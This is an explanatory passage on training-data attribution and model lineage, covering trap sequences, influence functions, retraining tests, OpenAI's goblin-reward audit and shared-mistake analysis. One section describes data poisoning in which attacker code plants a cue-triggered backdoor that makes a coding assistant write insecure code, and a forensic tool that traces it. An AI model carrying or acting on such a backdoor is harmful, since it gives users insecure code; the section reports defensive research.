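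Meeus and colleagues generated unplanted sequences in the same way and compared the two groups. They report the results as AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted sequence ranks as more familiar to the model than a randomly chosen unplanted one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
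| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest traps with the most copies worked at all well, and a thousand copies of 100 tokens is 100,000 tokens, about as long as the average book in the collection. That much added text would be unacceptable in a novel, but a website could hide it from readers, and Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a web crawler picks up a trap from an invisible part of a page. Stranger sequences were also easier to detect. Among the longest traps with the most copies, the AUC was around 0.65 for the most ordinary text and 0.8 for the oddest. Larger models memorise more, so they may need fewer copies than this small one did.

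Meeus and colleagues point out that developers mostly remove duplicates of whole documents, which leaves the traps in place, but a program that removed repeated passages would delete them. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a variant for that case, in which the author plants the original sequence once and slightly altered versions in the other places.

An AUC of 0.748 is too low to settle a dispute over one book, since an unplanted sequence would look more familiar to the model than a planted one about a quarter of the time. A publisher with many articles could get stronger evidence by generating two sequences for each article, planting one and keeping the other private as a control. With 20 articles and the same AUC, the planted sequence should look more familiar in about 15 pairs. If the developer had never used the articles, 15 or more would occur by chance about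 2% of the time. The publisher would still need the model's probability for each token, which many commercial chatbots don't provide.

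## Confirming a source in the training data

A watermark or a planted phrase can show that a certain kind of text was in the training data. Someone who has the data can also ask whether a particular text caused a particular answer, which is called training-data attribution. The table compares three tests.

| Test | What it computes | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Which parts of the answer also occur in the training text | Seconds per answer, once an index exists | It finds pages that had no effect and misses pages that used other words |
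| Influence estimate | Roughly how much training on a text changed the probability of the answer | A calculation through the whole model for every training text | The true source ranks low because the estimate is rough |
| Removal and retraining | What the model answers if it never saw the text | At least one training run per removal | Nothing changes, because other texts taught the same thing |

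Only removal tests the cause directly. Because it is so expensive, investigators mostly use the other two to decide what would be worth removing.

### Searching for the words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for the OLMo models, whose makers publish their training text. One model's training text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. That is too much text to scan for every question, so OLMoTrace uses an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the words that follow it. To look up a phrase, the program finds where the phrase would fall in that order. One of the two entries next to that place matches the most tokens from the start of the phrase.

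OLMoTrace does this from every position in the model's answer and keeps the longest matches. It then drops matches made up of common words, leaving about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. For an answer of about 450 tokens, the search takes 4.5 seconds on a machine with 40 terabytes of fast disks and no graphics processors.

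Liu and colleagues warn that a document found this way may not have caused the output. In one of their examples, an OLMo model wrote a Tolkien-style story that included "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in hobbit fan fiction. But the line comes from a film of *The Hobbit*, and many pages quote it. The model could have learned it from any of them, or put the five ordinary words together by itself.

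Search also misses sources that differ slightly in wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving only short pieces that many files share. The tool did well on pieces of seven tokens, but on pieces longer than 15 the true source no longer ranked first. The source of a false claim would be just as hard to find if the model learned the claim from a paraphrase or a page in another language.

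Text search is therefore most useful for listing possible sources and ruling some out. A search of GPT-3's training text for "vegetative electron microscopy" would show whether the text contained the 1959 scan, the 2017 paper or both. If it contained both, the search couldn't show which one the model learned the phrase from.

### Estimating influence

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower its loss on the training text. An influence function estimates how much training on one text lowered the loss on a particular answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, give the formula as

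influence(*d*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*d*)

Here *d* is a training text and *q* is a question together with the answer being investigated. The gradient ∇L(*q*) is a list with one number for each parameter, giving the change in the loss on the answer if that parameter increased slightly. ∇L(*d*) is the same list for the training text. The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on *d* also makes the answer more probable, and the influence is positive.

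H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the training data curves as the parameters change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less weight to changes along which the loss curves sharply. Suppose a model has only two parameters, the gradient for a wrong answer is (2, 1), and the gradients for pages A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 3). Without H, the influences are 2 for A and 3 for B. But if the loss curves six times as sharply for the second parameter as for the first, H⁻¹ divides the second parameter's contribution by six relative to the first's. B's influence drops to 0.5, and A becomes the more likely source.

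A real model has billions of parameters, so its Hessian would have billions of rows and columns. Methods differ mainly in how they approximate it, but even with an approximation they need a gradient for every training text. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) stored compressed gradients for 365 million passages and a model with 8 billion parameters. The gradients took up 87 terabytes, about twice the disk space of OLMoTrace, which covers about 29 times as much text. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) work in the opposite direction, from the output to the training texts. They adjust the model slightly to make its own output more or less likely, and measure which training texts become easier or harder to predict.

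### Matching passages and influential passages

Chang and colleagues also tested whether the passages that state a fact are the ones that influence the model. They took 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. For each fact, they selected ten training passages with BM25 and ten with TrackStar, their own influence method. They then gave the model one extra training step on each passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

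| Method | Facts for which at least one of the ten passages states the fact | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had over twice the effect on the model. Some of TrackStar's passages share almost no words with the question or the answer. For example, its top passage for the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra, which doesn't mention Germany. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed Ethiopia's capital from the name. Other passages look like noise, such as one from a podcast about comics for the question of where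 Cadillac was founded.

TrackStar found a passage stating the model's wrong answer for only 28.5% of the 1,592 questions the model got wrong. Many of those answers were acceptable, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais, whom the answer key listed as a comedian. In most of the other cases, the passages were only somewhat related to the question or the answer. When the model answered that the word "Présent" was English, one of TrackStar's passages was a website's message, repeated many times, that an entry was "only available in" English and other languages. So the model may give a wrong answer that no page in its training data states. But the 28.5% is probably too low, because TrackStar also failed to find a supporting passage for nearly half of the true facts.

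The comparison is biased in TrackStar's favour, because an influence function approximates the effect of a small training step, and Chang and colleagues used such a step as the test. They also took the step after training had finished. A model that learned a fact from a passage early on has little more to learn from it, so the passage may have a small effect even if it was the original source.

### A benchmark with known sources

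To find out how often influence methods identify the true source, Yu and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model invented facts. One set described made-up functions that each return a constant value. The function names were new tokens, so the model could only have learned the values from the researchers' documents. The researchers varied the number of documents per function from 1 to 50 and measured recall. With 50 documents per function, for example, recall is the share of those 50 that a method ranks in its top 50.

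As the number of documents rose, recall fell for two gradient-based methods, from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. All other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35. Yu and colleagues then added irrelevant documents with the same wording as the test questions, which drove TRAK's recall to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout, but its task was unusually easy because each function had a unique name, and false claims on the web seldom include such an identifier.

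Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two causes. The first is that a document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few of them may state the fact. The second is that the usual loss gives little weight to tokens the model already predicts well. If the model gives a token probability *p*, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − *p*) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where the negative log-odds is −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At *p* = 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so the words that taught the fact barely count once the model has learned them. Using the negative log-odds and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

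They also removed the highest-ranked documents from a different collection of facts and retrained the model. With the corrections, removing the documents that EK-FAC chose lowered accuracy by 46%, compared with 30% before. This drop in accuracy is better evidence than recall, because it shows the model depended on the documents. The main set of attribution runs took about 2,400 hours on high-end graphics processors, for a fairly small model and small sets of documents.

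The result can depend on which attribution method is used. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. When they used word-overlap methods to predict the rankings of gradient methods, or the reverse, average accuracy never exceeded 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Jiao (2025), in *DATE-LM*, also found that no method was best on every task. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could try several methods and report only the one that points to the source they wanted to implicate. An investigator can guard against this by choosing the method before looking at the results.

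### Removing the text and training again

Removing one text and retraining once is not enough, because training involves chance. Two models trained on the same data still differ if they start from different random numbers or see the data in a different order. Accounting for this takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the effects of removing 50 texts, one at a time, from the training data of the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. The experiment was repeated with 50 random starting points. Each repetition required one model trained on all the data and 50 models each trained with one text missing, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

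Unlearning, in which further training suppresses what a model learned from a text, is a substitute that takes less compute. According to *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), the suppressed behaviour can return when someone trains the model on unrelated facts, and unlearning can damage what the model knows about neighbouring subjects. If a wrong answer disappears after unlearning, the text may have caused the answer, or unlearning may have harmed the model's knowledge of the whole topic.

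In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested their tracing tool, CodeTracer, on planted examples, so they knew the right answer in advance. They imitated attackers who publish code that teaches a programming assistant to write insecure code when a certain cue appears. They usually mixed 20 such examples into 80,000 clean files and fine-tuned a model on the mixture. Given one insecure output, CodeTracer uses a language model to summarise the unsafe behaviour, searches for the files with the most similar code, and uses the language model again to judge whether each file does the same thing.

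The tool missed fewer than 3% of the planted files. According to Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants*, it took about 47 seconds and a third of a dollar per case. Its low false-alarm rate is less impressive, because the search passes only 500 files to the language model. Even if the model had flagged all 500, only about 480 of the 80,000 clean files, or 0.6%, would have been false alarms.

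CodeTracer checks whether a file resembles the bad output, which doesn't establish that the file influenced it. An ordinary file with the same security flaw could have contributed to the output, but the scoring would count it as clean. Help Net Security reports that removing the files CodeTracer had identified brought the attacks' success rate close to zero, which is better evidence of influence. However, this case was favourable for tracing because a small group of files really was the source.

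### Where OpenAI's goblins came from

A developer can search for the cause of a model's behaviour in its training rewards as well as its training text. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a search, which followed the company's models starting to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Calling a software fault "a little goblin" is odd rather than false, but finding the origin of the habit requires the same kind of reasoning as finding the origin of a wrong answer.

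OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. With GPT-5.4 the habit became more noticeable, and the company found that it was concentrated among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Relative to their share of responses, the two groups compare as follows:

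Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34

A Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of the others.

OpenAI used this concentration to test a rival explanation, that the models had picked up a general trend on the Internet. Such a trend should have affected all personalities more evenly. This is a reasonable argument against the trend as the only cause, but other factors could also explain the concentration. The Nerdy personality had standing instructions to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world, which OpenAI accepts as part of the explanation. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

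OpenAI next audited the rewards used in post-training, in which a model writes many answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The audit compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets audited. A reward with no such preference would do so in about half.

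This is the strongest part of the account, because comparing answers to the same task rules out differences in what users asked. It is still a correlation, and answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, so that playfulness may have earned the reward. OpenAI's explanation works in either case, since training would make goblins more common even if they only accompanied the rewarded style.

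The model also mentioned goblins and gremlins without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only with it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from one setting to the other. It adds that the model's answers became examples for later training, and that a search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many with "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality.

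Mentions would also have risen in parallel if something else in training had encouraged goblins everywhere. The search of the examples shows that the words were present, but not that they had an effect. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 when OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this removed the instructions from a model that had already finished training, so it is evidence about the instructions and not about the reward. OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Because it made both changes together, their effects can't be separated, and it gives no results for a model trained afterward.

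The direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and count how often each mentions goblins. OpenAI reports no such comparison. The reward probably strengthened the habit within the Nerdy personality, but the evidence that it caused the habit elsewhere is weaker. Outsiders can count goblins in the models' answers, and they can run Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, without its instruction to avoid the creatures, because the company published a command that removes it. They can't inspect the rewards or the training examples, so they have to trust OpenAI's account of the most important steps.

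### When removing any one source changes nothing

Researchers at MIT have found cases in which even exact removal fails to identify a source. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise from a random image in many small steps. They built an ensemble, of a kind they first described in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), in which several separately trained models each predict the next step and the program averages their predictions. Each model is trained on only part of the data, so the researchers can remove an image without retraining by switching off every model that was trained on it.

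The images have to be distributed so that removing one doesn't remove another. Suppose there are six components and each image goes to a different set of three. There are 20 ways to choose three from six, so this works for 20 images. Switching off the three components that received one image leaves the other three, and every other image went to at least one of those. With 20 components and ten per image, there are 184,756 possible sets, more than enough for the largest dataset in the study.

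Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images. For each generated picture, they removed every training image in turn, regenerated the picture from the same random noise, and recorded the largest change. In some ensembles they instead removed all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. The largest change shrank as the training set grew, a pattern they call attribution decay. For the largest sets, removing any one image, person or artist usually made little difference.

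Resemblance also became a poor guide to a picture's source as the training set grew. One picture from an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks most closely matched a view of Castel Gandolfo by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work from the training data left the picture largely unchanged. In an ensemble trained on only 1,336 artworks, removing the work of the painter who made a picture's closest match changed that picture considerably.

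The decay could have come from the unusual design, so Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 ordinary models, nearly all with one image missing. Removing an image again had less effect when the training set was larger, but these sets had only 256 and 1,024 images of handwritten digits. The evidence for large datasets comes only from ensembles. Averaging may make an ensemble less dependent on one image than a single model is, because components that weren't trained on the image dilute its effect. Dai and Gifford also note that commercial generators reproduce a training image almost exactly at a rate of about one in a million, and such a copy can still have an identifiable source.

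### Whether "no single source" means "no source"

In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai argues that if removing each piece of data in turn leaves the output unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one of them. That is true of each piece taken alone, but it doesn't follow that the pieces together had no effect. Suppose ten web pages contain the same misprint, and each has an even chance of teaching it to a model. The probability that the model learns the misprint is

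with all ten pages: 1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9%
with any nine: 1 − 0.5⁹ = 99.8%
with none: 0%

Removing the ten pages one at a time would make it seem that none of them was the source, although the misprint could only have come from them. The Getty watermarks are likely a real case of this, since they probably came from many different photographs. Removing one photograph would have changed nothing, but removing all of Getty's should have stopped the watermarks.

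Dai and Gifford suspect that this redundancy causes the decay, and they say their results don't rule out tracing an output to a larger group. The decay persisted when they removed random groups of images, each about 1% of the training data. But plenty of similar images remained each time, so this didn't test the effect of removing every image of one kind.

Even an artist's complete works may be too small a group to remove. Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asked Dai whether a generator could still imitate David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* if its training data contained none of his work. Dai called such scenarios speculative but said it could if other images in the data had traces of the painting. Parodies and photographs of the gallery would contain some of these traces. So if the output doesn't change after an artist's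 work is removed, the artist may still have influenced it through other people's pictures.

According to MIT, it is not yet known whether the same decay occurs in language models. Dai and Gifford think it is likely in other kinds of model, since redundancy is a property of the data. They are probably right about popular misconceptions that thousands of pages repeat, and looking for a single responsible page would be pointless in those cases. A phrase like "vegetative electron microscopy", which occurred on only a few pages when GPT-3 was trained, is a much better candidate for tracing. Yu and colleagues' retraining test also shows that removing a well-chosen group of documents can have a large effect on a language model, at least after fine-tuning on a small collection.

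Small changes are also harder to see in text than in images. An image can change slightly, but a model that always picks the most probable word will give the same answer until another word becomes more probable. Removing a page might lower the probability of a wrong answer from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the output. An investigator running a removal test on text should therefore record the probability of the wrong answer, and should remove all known copies and paraphrases of the claim together.

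## Shared mistakes as evidence that two models are related

Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data or retrain the model, but they can ask two models the same questions and compare the wrong answers. A model built from another company's model, or trained on its outputs, should inherit some of its mistakes, as a copied manuscript inherits errors from its source. Researchers call this relation lineage. However, unrelated models also share many mistakes, so shared mistakes alone don't prove lineage.

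### Measuring error agreement

Error agreement is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In this invented test, each question has four options.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A | C | D | B | A | C | B | D | A | C |
| Model X | A | B | D | C | D | A | B | C | A | C |
| Model Y | A | B | D | C | D | D | A | D | A | C |

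Models X and Y are both wrong on questions 2, 4, 5 and 6, and they choose the same wrong option on all but question 6. Their error agreement is therefore 3 out of 4, or 75%. Models that picked wrong options at random would agree a third of the time, so X and Y look related.

But suppose that on questions 2 and 4, 90% of models that fail choose the same option as X and Y, while on question 5 only 10% do. Suppose also that a relative of X would repeat any of X's mistakes with probability 0.95. The matches on questions 2 and 4 then each have a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06. The match on question 5 has a ratio of 0.95/0.1, or 9.5, so nearly all the evidence comes from question 5.

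High accuracy makes this problem worse. Accurate models get most ordinary questions right, so the questions they both miss tend to have a very tempting wrong option or, as Bradley found, a faulty key. For example, a test might have 1,000 four-option questions, 50 of which have a wrong option so tempting that every model that misses the question picks it. On the other 950, models that miss a question choose among the wrong options at random. If two unrelated weak models each miss all 50 tempting questions and 300 ordinary ones, their error agreement will be about 56%. If two unrelated strong models each miss 40 tempting questions and only 19 ordinary ones, it will be about 99%.

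Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a measure that corrects for tempting options. They count matching wrong answers as a share of the cases in which at least one model is wrong, which for X and Y is 3 of 6, or 0.5. They then estimate what this share would be if the models failed independently:

expected = *p*ₓ*p*ᵧ / (*p*ₓ + *p*ᵧ − *p*ₓ*p*ᵧ) × *h*

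Here *p*ₓ and *p*ᵧ are the two models' error rates, and the fraction is the probability that both are wrong if at least one is. The last term, *h*, is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match when they come from other models. X and Y each miss half the questions, so the fraction is 1/3. If *h* is 0.6, the expected share is 0.2, and the corrected agreement is

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.375

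A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 is the maximum. If the other models had chosen wrong options at random, *h* would be 1/3 and κ would be 0.44.

This corrects for tempting options but not for difficulty. The formula assumes that Y is no more likely to get a question wrong when X does, but most models get hard questions wrong. Unrelated models will therefore often have a κ above zero, so an investigator has to compare the κ of a suspected pair with that of many other pairs.

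Tieman and Markou did this for 38 models on ten tests, with five attempts at each question. They also had the models respond to 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how much two models' responses had in common by compressing them together. The average κ was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Models with similar writing therefore tend to fail alike, though the association is modest. Even the least similar pairs agreed more than the formula predicts.

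### Agreement on two leaderboards

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured error agreement on two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They used regression to estimate how much each shared characteristic adds to agreement when the others stay the same. The last row of the table is the sum of three of their coefficients.

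| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong choices were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average error agreement | 42.3% | 60% |
| Effect of the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of the same base architecture | +7.6 points | Not estimated |
| Effect of both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

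The chance level is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the chance level. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés suited job descriptions, counting differences from human ratings as errors. More accurate models again had more similar errors, but the effect of coming from the same company was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

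On HELM, high accuracy raised agreement about six times as much as coming from the same company did. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging even when they look different on the surface. They may be right, but the invented test of 1,000 questions shows the same trend without any convergence, and a chance level based on random choices doesn't account for that. A fairer comparison would measure agreement within weak pairs and within strong pairs on the same questions.

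Very high agreement is more informative. When Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is consistent with the vision model having been built on the text model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. Both were wrong on about 3,100 questions (22%), and they chose different options on only about four of these. Even if each of those questions had one wrong option that 95% of failing models chose, two unrelated models would differ on about 300.

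Tempting options therefore can't explain this pair's shared mistakes. The two models may have a shared origin, but the leaderboard could also have recorded one model's answers under both names, or a service could have supplied the same model for both. Ruling out the last two explanations would require running both models again.

### Shared mistakes in newer models

Models from 2025 and 2026 still share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, without web access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

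This figure may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM. It seems to be the share of models that chose the most popular wrong option, among those that missed the question. If so, a question missed by only one model counts as 100%, and two models that guess at random among three wrong options would average 67%.

A vote among the models gives clearer evidence that their failures aren't independent. The 15 models were right about 75% of the time on average. If they had failed independently, the majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions, but it was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Unrelated models could also fail together like this if the same questions were hard for all of them. All 15 models missed the same five questions, and for two of these the right option was "both" or "none". Manrique and colleagues found that models tended to pick a concrete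 answer instead. Other questions that nearly every model missed depended on a document missing from the prompt, and one had a self-contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)".

Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. This put Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and not with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they conclude that shared answers reflect ability more than lineage. Their measure partly guarantees this result, because it counts shared right answers as agreement. Opus was right on 86.9% of the questions and Gemini on 90.5%, so they must have given the same right answer to at least 77.4%. Sonnet was right on 80.3%, so the minimum for Opus and Sonnet is 67.2%. Grouping the models by error agreement would be a better test of lineage.

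Two models may also give the same wrong answer because they favour the same letter. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes repeated runs on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong on 28% of the questions it was tested on, no matter who ran them, so random sampling was not the main cause of those errors. But when the researchers shuffled the options on 48 questions, accuracy fell and the model chose D too rarely, whatever text was next to it, so some of the consistency came from the position of the options. A few of the questions also seemed ambiguous or to have the wrong answer in the key.

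Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mainly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every rotation of the answer options, the remaining pattern was barely significant. Ali linked it to Llama-3.2-1B and two pairs of nearly identical models, but only after seeing the results.

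### Separating the explanations

Seven causes could lead two models to share a mistake. For each one, the table gives an observation that would favour it over the other six.

| Cause | Observation that favours it |
|---|---|
| Faulty answer key | A specialist who hasn't seen the key gives the same answer as the models |
| Preference for a letter | The models keep choosing the same letter when the options change places |
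| Tempting option | The mistake disappears when the investigator replaces that option or asks the question without options |
| Overlapping web text | The mistake also appears without options, in models from many companies, and before post-training |
| Similar post-training | The mistake appears only after post-training, in several models trained on similar examples and rewards |
| Training on another model's output | Mistakes peculiar to one model appear in another that was trained after its release and has a different tokenizer |
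| Common ancestry | The models also share arbitrary features, such as the tokens they can't repeat |

The first three causes are the easiest to check because an investigator needs only the questions and access to the models. Checking the others often requires versions of the models from before post-training, which many companies don't release.

Some of the causes also overlap. A wrong option may be tempting because many web pages state it as fact, and then the models should give the same wrong answer when asked without options. The web also contains a lot of chatbot text, so a developer may unintentionally train on another model's output.

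Common ancestry is particularly hard to distinguish from deliberate training on another model's output. A developer can train its own model, which has its own tokenizer, on thousands of another model's answers until the model repeats many of the same mistakes. Shared gaps in the vocabulary, like those Land and Bartolo found in Mistral's and Meta's models, are better evidence of ancestry than shared answers, because this kind of training probably wouldn't produce them.

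### Unanimous mistakes about writing systems

Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked four models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek, ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether people write it from right to left. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 questions. Fukui concludes that the models learned the same distorted picture of non-Western scripts from web text they were all trained on.

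On a yes-or-no question, models that are wrong must agree, so error agreement is 100% whatever the cause. The only informative result is how often all four are wrong at once. Their accuracies were 74.5%, 79.4%, 81.5% and 81.2%, so if they failed independently and all questions were equally hard, the expected number of unanimous errors would be

3,000 × 0.255 × 0.206 × 0.185 × 0.188 ≈ 5.5

The actual number is about 30 times as high, so the four models tend to fail on the same items. Shared text could cause this, but so could a faulty answer key. If the key were wrong on 172 items, or 5.7% of the total, four models that answered all of those items correctly would produce this result.

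Several of the examples Fukui lists do look like problems with the key. The key lists the Arabic script and Japanese hiragana as not using diacritics, though Arabic marks short vowels with them and hiragana uses two small strokes to turn *ka* into *ga*. It lists Egyptian demotic as not written from right to left, but Egyptologists generally describe it as a right-to-left script. It also lists traditional Mongolian as a left-to-right script, but Mongolian is written in vertical columns that are ordered from left to right, so "no" is a reasonable answer.

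The largest group of unanimous errors, 75 of the 172, concerns whether a script is "used for religion". The answer key has "no" for Manchu and Mongolian because neither is primarily religious, but Fukui acknowledges that people used both to copy Buddhist texts. Excluding this question leaves 97 errors, 62.9% of which concern pictographic origin, diacritics or writing direction. Fukui accepts that the answer key may be debatable there too.

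Fukui's other main evidence is that the models' error patterns across the ten questions correlate at 0.85 to 0.98. But Fukui correlates deviations, calculated by subtracting an expected error rate from each model's actual rate. The expected rates come from the answer key, so they are the same for every model, and subtracting the same numbers from two unrelated sets of results can make them look alike. The invented figures below are rates of wrongly answering "yes".

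| | Expected rate | Model 1 | Model 2 | Deviation, model 1 | Deviation, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common feature | 90% | 20% | 40% | −70 | −50 |
| Rare feature | 10% | 40% | 20% | +30 | +10 |

Model 1 makes more errors on the rare feature and model 2 makes fewer, yet both deviations rise. Fukui reports that the actual error rates correlate less strongly than the deviations, as we would expect if the subtraction used to calculate the deviations adds to their correlation.

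Shared training text may still explain some of the 172 errors. To find out, specialists could first recode the disputed items without seeing the models' answers, as Fukui recommends. An investigator could then ask questions with many possible wrong answers, such as the year someone invented a script. If four models all gave the same wrong year, that would be much better evidence of a shared source, especially if a search of an open model's training text also turned up that year.

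### Models that give another model's name

In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3, a model from a Chinese company, often said it was ChatGPT. In one informal test, it did so in five of eight answers. Kun Li and colleagues tested 27 models that year and found confusion about identity in seven. Many people took such answers as proof that the developer had trained its model on a competitor's output.

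Developers have mostly blamed text collected from the web. In 2023 xAI's Grok refused a request, citing OpenAI's policy, and an xAI engineer said the company had accidentally collected some of the many ChatGPT outputs online. DeepSeek later said in a *Nature* paper that it hadn't intentionally included text generated by OpenAI's models in the final stage of pretraining, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers from them. These explanations are in the companies' interest but plausible. Li and colleagues also compared the models' outputs and attributed the confusion to hallucination rather than copying.

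Calling itself ChatGPT is weak evidence that a model was deliberately trained on ChatGPT's answers, because "I am ChatGPT" is a common sentence on the web. Suppose a model would give that name with probability 0.6 if its developer had done this, and 0.3 if the developer had only collected web pages. The likelihood ratio is 2. A correct name is also weak evidence against copying, since a developer can fix the name with a few training examples or a line in the system prompt. Editors of manuscripts would reject such an error as evidence of copying because a scribe could easily correct it.

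DeepSeek may still have trained on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of this but didn't publish the details. Records of who sent which requests to OpenAI's models would be far better evidence than what DeepSeek's model calls itself.

### Tests designed to detect lineage

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. Overall similarity alone therefore can't reliably show that one model was derived from another.

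*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model is related to a source model by measuring how often it repeats the source's unusual mistakes. The method, named after the family trees that editors draw of manuscripts, starts with 3,000 four-option questions and a source model whose token probabilities the investigator can read. It keeps questions on which the source gives the same wrong answer when the options are rotated and favors that answer by a wide margin. To exclude common mistakes, it drops questions on which an unrelated model, Phi-3.5-mini, often gives the same wrong answer. The investigator puts the best 40 questions to the suspect model, each with the options in four orders. The score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the source's mistakes.

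In one example, the source model was Qwen-2.5-7B. On 40 random questions, a further-trained version of it matched 32 of the source model's answers, and Qwen3-1.7B, which Zhang and colleagues class as unrelated, matched 21. On 40 selected questions, the further-trained version matched 39 and Qwen3-1.7B matched 10, about as many as random choice among four options would give.

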